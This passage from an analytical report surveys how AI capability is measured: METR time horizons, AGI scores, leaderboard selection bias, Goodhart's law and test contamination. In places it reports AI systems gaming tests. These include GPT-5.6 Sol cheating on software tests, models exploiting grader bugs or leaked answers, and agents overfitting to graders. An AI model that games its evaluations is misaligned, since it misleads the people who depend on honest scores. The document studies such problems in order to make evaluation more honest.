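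The ECI gives a similar rate of progress. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence, since both measures cover the same models on similar tasks, and the conversion rate comes from comparing them.

### Where the time scale ran out

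A suite can measure a model's horizon only if it contains tasks that the model usually fails. METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the larger suite, so METR had little data for setting an upper limit.

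Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of METR's task suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added the model in May 2026 with a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR regards measurements beyond 16 hours as unreliable. In June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts at cheating.

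METR has since turned to other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) used five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, METR published an updated time-horizon plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

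Some of the new tasks call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer software tasks would not have revealed either weakness. Success at a task that a program can check is weak evidence of success at one that only an expert can judge, even if both would take an expert twenty hours.

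METR has also tried a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each allowed up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. An agent is better value than people only below its expenditure horizon. The measure includes computing costs, which a time horizon leaves out, and does not require pass-or-fail scoring. So far, though, it has been applied to only one task, and METR considers its estimate of human spending very uncertain.

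### The AGI score

An assessor could use a score with human ability at the top to see how much an AI system still lacks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *A Definition of AGI*. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results by finding groups of abilities that vary together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and many narrower ones within them. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad areas for AI and gave each one 10% of the total. A system that scored 100% would be an AGI.

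| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. Either way, the total roughly doubled in two years, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

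GPT-5's total of 57% depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to favour breadth. Speed, which includes reaction time and how fast the system can move a pointer, counts for as much as reasoning. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed and only three on reasoning, and it would have 60% without the speed category. The scoring also gives no reason to think that the missing 43 points will take about as much work as the first 57. For both reasons, a score of 57% does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to AGI.

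The percentages also come from tests that are not fully standardised. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks with examples rather than a fixed dataset, so that anyone can assess a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This prevents developers from training on one known set of questions, but two assessors may arrive at different totals. Burnell and colleagues also criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A score given as a percentage of a "well-educated adult" standard means more if such adults have been measured on the same tasks.

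### Penalising weak areas

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system could score 90% with perfect marks in nine areas and no ability to reason. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence, because the abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and lasting learning needs long-term memory. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean:

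$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{p} + s_2^{p} + \cdots + s_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

- s with a subscript is the score in one area, and n is the number of areas. Fourati replaces any score of zero with a tiny floor, 0.000001, so that the formula still works.
- p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores severely.

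At p = 0 the formula as written would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the value that the formula approaches. Choosing one p would simply be another contestable choice, so he averages over all values from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\text{AGI}_p\,dp$$

Two systems can both average 57 across ten areas even if one scores 57 in every area and the other scores 71.25 in eight and zero in two.

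| Measure | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 57 | 57 |
| p = 0.5 | 57 | 46 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 57 | 5 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 57 | 0 |
| Coherence score, the average over p | 57 | 20 |

The even system scores 57 at every value of p, because the mean of ten equal numbers is always that number. The uneven system scores about 71.25 × 0.8^(1/p) when p is well above zero, because its two zeros add almost nothing to the sum. At p = 0.5, this is 71.25 × 0.64, or about 46. At p = 0 and below, the score depends heavily on the floor and drops sharply.

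The method lowers GPT-4's AGI score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because a percentage on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how hard its makers chose to make the puzzles, and GPT-5's scores on an easier set would have been closer to the ordinary average.

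The floor causes a more serious problem. If the uneven system scored 1 instead of 0 in its two weak areas, its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 57.2, but its coherence score would rise from 20 to 30. A test can easily miss the difference between 0 and 1, because a system that gets 1% of questions right will get every question wrong on a 50-question test about 60% of the time. The result also depends on the scale. Fourati defines scores as running from 0 to 100, but his 16% for GPT-5's geometric mean comes out only if they run from 0 to 1. With the same floor on a scale of 0 to 100, it would be about 10%.

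Fourati is right that an average can hide a disabling weakness, but which weaknesses are disabling depends on the job and the equipment. A model that cannot store new memories would be a poor family doctor but might translate contracts well. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that retained GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and condensed its history made up for much of what the model would otherwise have forgotten. An assessor can warn readers of a weakness as well with the average and the lowest area score as with the coherence score, and without needing the floor.

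### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid combining the ten faculties at all. Eight of their faculties are building blocks, such as attention and memory, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several of these together. The assessment has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, stay private, and vary in format and in how hard people find them, and an independent body should check both tasks and results.
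2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults under the same conditions.
3. Plot the system's ten percentiles side by side.

They suggest how to read some possible profiles. A system below the median person on any faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want further checks before drawing a conclusion, because no sample captures everything people can do.

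Beating the median on all ten faculties is a high standard. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet it. The scores are related, but even if they were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in eleven would. A system could therefore miss this standard and still be as versatile as most adults.

Assessors still have to choose weights, because each faculty covers many abilities and dozens of task results must be combined into one score for, say, memory. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and item response models like Epoch's as options. They also ask assessors to report uncertainty from three sources: the quality of the tasks, how well those tasks capture the faculty, and random variation in the system's answers. Repeating a test reduces only the random variation, so a bad attention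 test will still measure something other than attention after a thousand runs.

In March 2026 the framework was still a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and several of the faculties had few good tests. To fill the gaps, Google and Kaggle announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues invited entries until 16 April and promised results on 1 June. Entrants could try their tests on a range of leading models, which helps with the first stage. To produce a real profile, someone would also have to recruit the human sample and have an independent body check the results.

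### Whether human categories fit machines

The categories in both the AGI score and the DeepMind profile come from research on people. Psychologists group two tests together largely because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Among people, a short test can therefore stand in for a broad ability. For example, someone who can repeat a long string of digits probably has a good working memory in other respects. But a language model can repeat thousands of digits because they are all in its input, and this may reveal little about whether it can keep track of a changing situation.

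GPT-5 received full marks in reading, writing and mathematics but none for forming new long-term memories. This profile was normal among AI systems in 2025, but a person with it would be a rare neurological case. Categories that summarise human differences well may therefore group abilities that are separate in machines, or split abilities that develop together in machines.

Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and they note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance directly with lidar, a laser sensor. They defend the framework on the grounds that it concerns what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. This justifies using it as a checklist, because if AGI means matching human abilities, a list of those abilities is the natural place to start. But the defence applies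 only to abilities that somebody has tested. To infer the rest of a faculty from a few tasks, an assessor needs evidence that performance on such tasks is correlated in machines, and human data cannot provide it.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence from evaluation altogether. They argue that tests of intelligence rest on three separate assumptions: that a system should do well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks is the right one (stability), and that a real inner capacity explains success (realism). They keep only the first. Their basic measure is the average performance to expect on a task drawn from some environment:

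$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here f is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how often each kind of task comes up. Testing on more tasks makes the estimate more accurate. With 16 independent tasks, the error is about a quarter of the error with one. This assumes the tester draws tasks at random from Q, but most benchmark collections contain tasks that researchers found practical to write and mark. Someone also has to choose Q, which raises the same problem as choosing weights. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, which leaves open what the sample should represent.

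They anticipate the objection that intelligence is real because people who are good at one thing are often good at others. They reply that overlapping demands among tasks could produce the same correlations, so the simpler explanation doesn't involve intelligence. They answer the objection that a good specialist system is enough by arguing that such systems fail when the work changes. They also deny that the field already measures generality, since people still treat high scores on single tests as signs of intelligence.

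The first reply is a persuasive argument against an inner capacity, but Dhar and colleagues go too far when they conclude that assuming one has no practical benefit. The ECI assumes a single underlying number, which lets Epoch estimate how a model would score on a benchmark it has never taken. Krakauer's paper distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, and an assessor can use the summary without believing in the cause.

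An average also hides where a system fails. One model may fail only at the hardest tasks, while another with the same average fails at some easy ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot the success rate ψ (psi) against difficulty h and measure how widely success is spread:

$$S_M^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h}_M)^2\,\psi_M(h)\,dh$$

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks at which the model succeeds. Their measure of generality is 1/S, so a model counts as more general when its successes are concentrated in a narrow range of difficulty.

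| System | Succeeds | Total area under its curve | Generality, 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always up to difficulty 5, never beyond | 5 | 0.31 |
| B | half the time up to difficulty 10, never beyond | 5 | 0.15 |
| C | always up to difficulty 10, never beyond | 10 | 0.11 |

The comparison of A and B makes sense, since they succeed equally often overall and A is more predictable because it never fails at anything easy. But C gets the lowest generality even though it can do everything that A and B can and more. As written, the measure is useful only for comparing systems with about the same total. It would need a correction for overall ability to be usable for tracking progress.

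The underlying idea still holds, and METR's curve already contains a version of it. If difficulty is measured by human time, a steep slope means that a model completes nearly all tasks below its horizon and few above it. Opus 4.5's gentle slope means that its failures were spread across short and long tasks. A later model with the same 289-minute horizon and twice the slope would have an 80% horizon of 88 minutes instead of 27. Its headline figure would show no progress, even though the model would be much more dependable on short tasks.

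## Using evaluations while a system is being built

In an evaluation loop, developers change a model, score it, keep the change if the score has gone up, and repeat. This helps them improve the system, but it also makes the score harder to interpret, because they have chosen the system partly for doing well on that test.

### One turn of the loop

LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks that OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026, is a development test, which developers consult while they build a system. OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their time, but much of that time goes to sleeping and eating, which an assistant cannot do for them. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, OpenAI therefore asked about 4,000 people what they wanted help with. About 100 users then wrote tasks, supplied the personal details a model would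 need, and wrote rubrics listing what a good answer must contain. They had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone who proposed a financial planning task, for instance, was expected to have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

A team with a test like this can use it as follows:

1. Choose development tests that cover the abilities it wants to improve. LifeVal's tasks include finding a kindergarten after moving house and planning meals for a parent with diabetes.
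2. Change the system. If the model loses most of its marks on online forms, the team might add training on forms.
3. Score the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same harness.
4. Keep the change if the gain exceeds a margin set beforehand, and otherwise drop it.
5. After many such rounds, confirm the total gain on a test that the team has rarely used.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI wrote that it had used LifeVal over the past year to "measure and improve" its models. OpenAI researcher Jenny Yang said in TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı* that one purpose was to find weak areas. Playtech's *ChatGPT vrea să îți facă viața mai ușoară* (2026) gives overall LifeVal scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 80% for GPT-6 Astra.

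A rise of 31 points is good evidence that Astra does these tasks better. It is weaker evidence of improvement on everyday tasks in general, because OpenAI improved its models with this test in mind. Outsiders cannot yet carry out the fifth step because, as IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* points out, they lack the full task set, the scoring code and the margins of error. The five individual results in the press coverage run from 90.4% to 100%, well above the overall 80%, so they overstate performance on a typical task.

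### The luck in the best score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Its score will vary by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016, \text{ or } 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Now suppose a developer makes 27 variants that are all exactly this good, tests them all and publishes the best score. The highest of 27 independent results is, on average, about two standard errors above the true value, so the published score will be about 53%. On new questions, the same variant would score about 50%.

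Variants of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so luck inflates the best score less. If their scores have correlation ρ (rho), the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured the correlation among five versions of a small model. It was 0.46 when they simulated drawing different questions, but 0.92 when they simulated drawing different subjects for one of the two tests. The table applies both figures to the 1,000-question example.

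| Equal variants tested | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.46 | Inflation, correlation 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 27 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Yang and Chen recount that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model there before one release. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the Arena let a small group of preferred providers test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning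 about 64% of the votes. The researchers also entered their own variants on the live site and found that multiple entries could bring an advantage even when the models were identical.

The Arena's operators replied that they invited every provider to submit more models, and that a provider who submits fewer tests than another has not been treated unfairly. They also mocked the simulation, writing that by its logic Stephen Curry's record for three-point shots would be unfair because he is the best of a large pool of basketball players. They have a point when the variants really differ, since the provider then finds and releases a better model. But a provider that enters the same model several times can gain only by luck. The operators could remove most of that luck by calculating the published score only from votes cast after the provider has chosen an entry.

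Outsiders rarely know how many variants of a model a provider tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a provider could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant, given an assumption about how closely the variants are correlated. They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages results from six benchmarks. Even assuming no hidden variants, only three of the leads were significant. The models in the other pairs were too close to separate, so hidden selection hardly matters for them. The top model's lead was one of the three. Under the paper's two main assumptions about correlation, it would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27.

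### Why each look uses a test up

These calculations assume that the developer fixed the whole set of variants before seeing any scores. In that case a test can serve for a very long time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for k systems tested on n questions:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one score is wrong by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 1,000 questions, a tester can be 95% sure that a single system's score is within 4.3 percentage points of its true accuracy. With 100 systems, the tester can be 95% sure that all the scores are within 6.4 points, and with 10,000 systems, within 8.0. The margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of systems.

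In an evaluation loop, however, each new system depends on earlier scores, so the bound no longer holds. Every score carries a little information about the hidden answers, and a developer who acts on it builds some of that information into the next version. Blum and Hardt show how far this can go with an attack on a yes-or-no test that requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
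2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. For a 1,000-question test, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Random submissions | Best single score | Score after the majority vote | True accuracy |
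|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

In the second column, the attacker only picks the submission with the highest score. In the third, the attacker uses the scores to construct a new submission, and the error grows with the square root of k itself. Few developers would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps every change that raises its score, however slightly, does a milder version of it.

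The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, limits what the leaderboard reveals. The organiser sets a margin, such as one percentage point. If a new submission beats the participant's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it repeats the old one. If a participant's best score is 70%, a system that scores 70.6% leaves the display at 70%, and a system that scores 71.4% raises it to 71%. With this margin, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many systems the participant submits, so the leaderboard reveals little information.

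The Ladder's worst possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but the guarantee is loose for small tests. After 1,000 submissions to a 1,000-question test, it still allows errors of more than 30 points. The method did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin by comparing two systems question by question and requiring a gain of at least one standard error. Kaggle's ordinary scoring method strongly inflated the result, while the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from picking the best of the random submissions.

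A participant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each one gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of questions needed to keep the error within a given limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many questions.

### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

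Most leaderboards have no such protection, yet the damage has often been small. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, and scores on the public part of the test were no higher than on the part Kaggle kept back. Blum and Hardt suggest that many people already behave somewhat like the Ladder, pursuing a new version only when it is clearly better than the last.

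Image recognition provided a larger test of whether reusing a benchmark inflates scores. Researchers had been developing models against the same ImageNet test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If reuse had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that reuse was not the main cause of the fall.

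Models often make the same mistakes, which also helps to explain why reusing a test set does less harm than it could in the worst case. But the ImageNet evidence covers only new examples of the same task, so a model that keeps its rank on new photographs could still lose it on another kind of visual problem.

### Preparing for the kind of task

Developers can prepare a model for a test they have not seen by training it on similar tasks, as ARC Prize believes happened with its grid puzzles. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) show that such training distorts comparisons between models prepared to different degrees, though they do not consider it cheating.

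Researchers compared older language models with ones released after November 2023. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then trained every model on the same material relevant to each test and scored them again. Most of the newer models' advantage disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from preparation for the tests. The higher scores are still useful to someone who wants a model for exam questions, but they are misleading as a sign that newer models get more general ability from the same computing power.

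This kind of preparation has since become a large part of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment that supplies tools and marks the results, and training makes the behaviour that earned high marks more likely. Developers have to choose or build these environments, and an existing benchmark is a convenient template. For example, a team that wants better results on a test of fixing software bugs can collect thousands of other bugs and train the model to fix them.

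In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, blamed this practice for models being less useful than their high scores on hard tests suggested. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complained. He said developers don't have to choose pretraining data carefully because they use almost everything. They do have to choose what to train on in reinforcement learning, and researchers who want good results at a model's release take ideas from the evaluations. If the model also generalises poorly, it will do better on tests than in practical use.

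Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than one who does well after 100 hours. He offered his account as one possible explanation; another was that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. The experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues supports his point about preparation, since practice raised scores on the kind of task practised, but it did not measure usefulness at work.

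LifeVal partly responds to the same gap, because its tasks are based on what people said they wanted done. Training on such tasks should be more useful than training on exam questions, even if the model generalises poorly. A developer could test how far the improvement extends by withholding a whole category of tasks from training. If a model trained on shopping and childcare tasks also got better at dealing with government services, it would have learned more than the format of the tasks it had practised.

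### Loops run by AI agents

AI agents can now run much of the development loop themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own software. In each round it selects an earlier version of itself, proposes a change, and scores the new version on programming tasks. It keeps an archive of working versions, including some that are not the best so far, because they may lead to better ones later. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gain came from changes to the agent's tools and working methods.

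The agent's new methods also helped when the researchers substituted other language models and when they tested the agent on other programming languages. These results make it less likely that the agent had merely adapted to one set of bugs, although all the tests still involved programming.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler loop called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and measures how well the trained model predicts held-out text, in bits per byte. It keeps the edit only if the score improves. At about 12 experiments an hour, it can run roughly 100 overnight. Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent had tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. When he applied them to a larger model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model,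 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The larger model served as a check, which was needed because even if all 700 changes had been worthless and their results had varied independently, the best would have looked about three standard errors better than it was. A faster search can try more changes, but this increases the error only slowly. The greater risk is that an agent that can read the questions it got wrong may write changes that help with little besides those questions, or that exploit a flaw in the grader. An agent should therefore have no access to the final test or to any files or logs that contain the test's answers.

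### Dividing the tests

A team can get most of the benefit of an evaluation loop and still have a score worth publishing if it groups its tests by how often it uses them.

| Test | What the developers see | When they use it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | questions, answers and individual mistakes | after every change | whether to keep the change |
| Confirmation | only whether a candidate beats the last one by a set margin | for each serious candidate | whether the development gains are real |
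| Final | the overall score | once for each release, after the system is fixed | what the developer can claim in public |

Kaggle's contests have a simple version of this division. In the photo contest, 3,600 test items determined the public leaderboard, and another 8,400 determined the final ranking after the contest closed. Companies that write their own benchmarks have more trouble separating the two. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes GDPval, an earlier benchmark of professional work with 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI released 220. Withholding the other 1,100 makes it harder for other developers to train on them. For OpenAI's own models, those tasks are held out only if the company also keeps them from the people who train the models. An outside body could hold the final test instead.

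Final tests made of realistic tasks are expensive, but they can be small if the claimed gain is large. Suppose a final test had 100 everyday tasks, each marked pass or fail, and GPT-5.2 and Astra got different results on half of them. The standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 6 points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 31 points. Confirming a gain of 3 points would take thousands of tasks. The people who write the final test should not be the ones who wrote the development tests, and they should include kinds of task that the development tests leave out, since new questions in a familiar format would mainly reward preparation.

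A developer that submits several candidates to the final test should publish all their scores or test the winner again on new questions. Yang and Chen would also have leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer settled on them before seeing any results. Once the developer has studied a system's mistakes on a final test, that test becomes a development test, and the next release needs a new final test.

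## Checking whether a higher score means a more capable system

Developers who work to raise a score usually succeed, but their systems may not become equally more capable. This general problem is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In AI testing, the regularity is that models with higher scores also tend to be better at other work, and the pressure comes from training models to score well and choosing the ones that do.

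### Four ways a score can mislead

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), with examples from AI testing.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score differs from the ability by some error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors. | A company tests many variants of a model and publishes the best result. |
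| Extremal | Score and ability go together over the usual range but not at the extreme. | The best models have solved every fair task, and passing the flawed ones takes something other than skill. |
| Causal | Ability raises the score, but raising the score in another way does not raise ability. | A model memorises leaked answers. |
| Adversarial | Someone or something games the measure. | A model exploits a bug in the test software instead of doing the task. |

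The regressional mechanism usually does the least damage. Suppose each score is a model's ability plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case, which in terms of test scores is

$$\text{expected lead in ability} = \text{lead in score} \times \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

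Here σₐ is the standard deviation of ability among the models, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors. If these are 4 points and 2 points, the fraction is 16/20, or 0.8. A model that scores 10 points above average is probably about 8 points better than average. The score overstates the model's lead, but a higher score is still evidence of a better model.

This reassuring result depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law, where extreme values are much more common. If extreme errors are also more common than extreme differences in ability, score and ability are negatively correlated among the very top scores. A bug that lets a model pass every task would produce an extreme error, so a sudden huge gain needs more checking than a modest one.

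### When more optimisation makes a system worse

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise a proxy before true quality starts to fall. Their proxy was a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its preferences served to train smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that the proxy rated highest. They could check its true quality by asking the gold model. For this best-of-n selection they found

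$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

- R is the gain in true quality, as rated by the gold model.
- d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n selection equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.
- α (alpha) is the gain per unit of d at the start.
- β (beta) determines how quickly the gain wears off.

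The next table uses α = 1, β = 0.1 and the assumption that the proxy score rises in proportion to d, which is roughly what happened at high values.

| d | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

True quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. At d = 10 the answers are no better than at the start, although the proxy score has doubled since the peak. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop optimizing. These values of α and β keep the arithmetic easy, but they put the peak at a high d. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a d of only about 3.2.

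They proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Normally distributed errors would only have made true quality rise more slowly, so they attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because they were in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiment used a gold model in place of people, so it leaves out cases where people themselves prefer an answer that only looks right. It also leaves out deliberate gaming of the proxy, because the models of 2022 were too weak to do it.

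*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The formula that Gao and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the decline is less certain than the decline itself.

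In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much the peak in true quality rises when the proxy learns from more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, a developer who wants to optimise much harder needs vastly more data to do so safely.

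These formulas describe learned reward models, so they cannot predict when a benchmark score will stop tracking ability. But Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting to a finite test is a special case of Goodhart's law. In both settings, an assessor needs a second measure that nobody has optimised to find out whether true quality is still rising.

### Leaked questions

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. OpenAI checked for it in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks from open-source Python projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each of the three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task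 description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID.

This method can show that a model has seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised its score. New questions can help estimate that. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) keeps adding recent tasks from public software projects and scores each model only on tasks newer than its published training cutoff. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports on a study in which models such as OpenAI's o3-mini could repair most of the SWE-bench bugs but did worse on bugs from outside the benchmark.

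An assessor can also alter the old questions. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which rephrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted scores. Changing the names should not affect the answer of a model that understood the problem.

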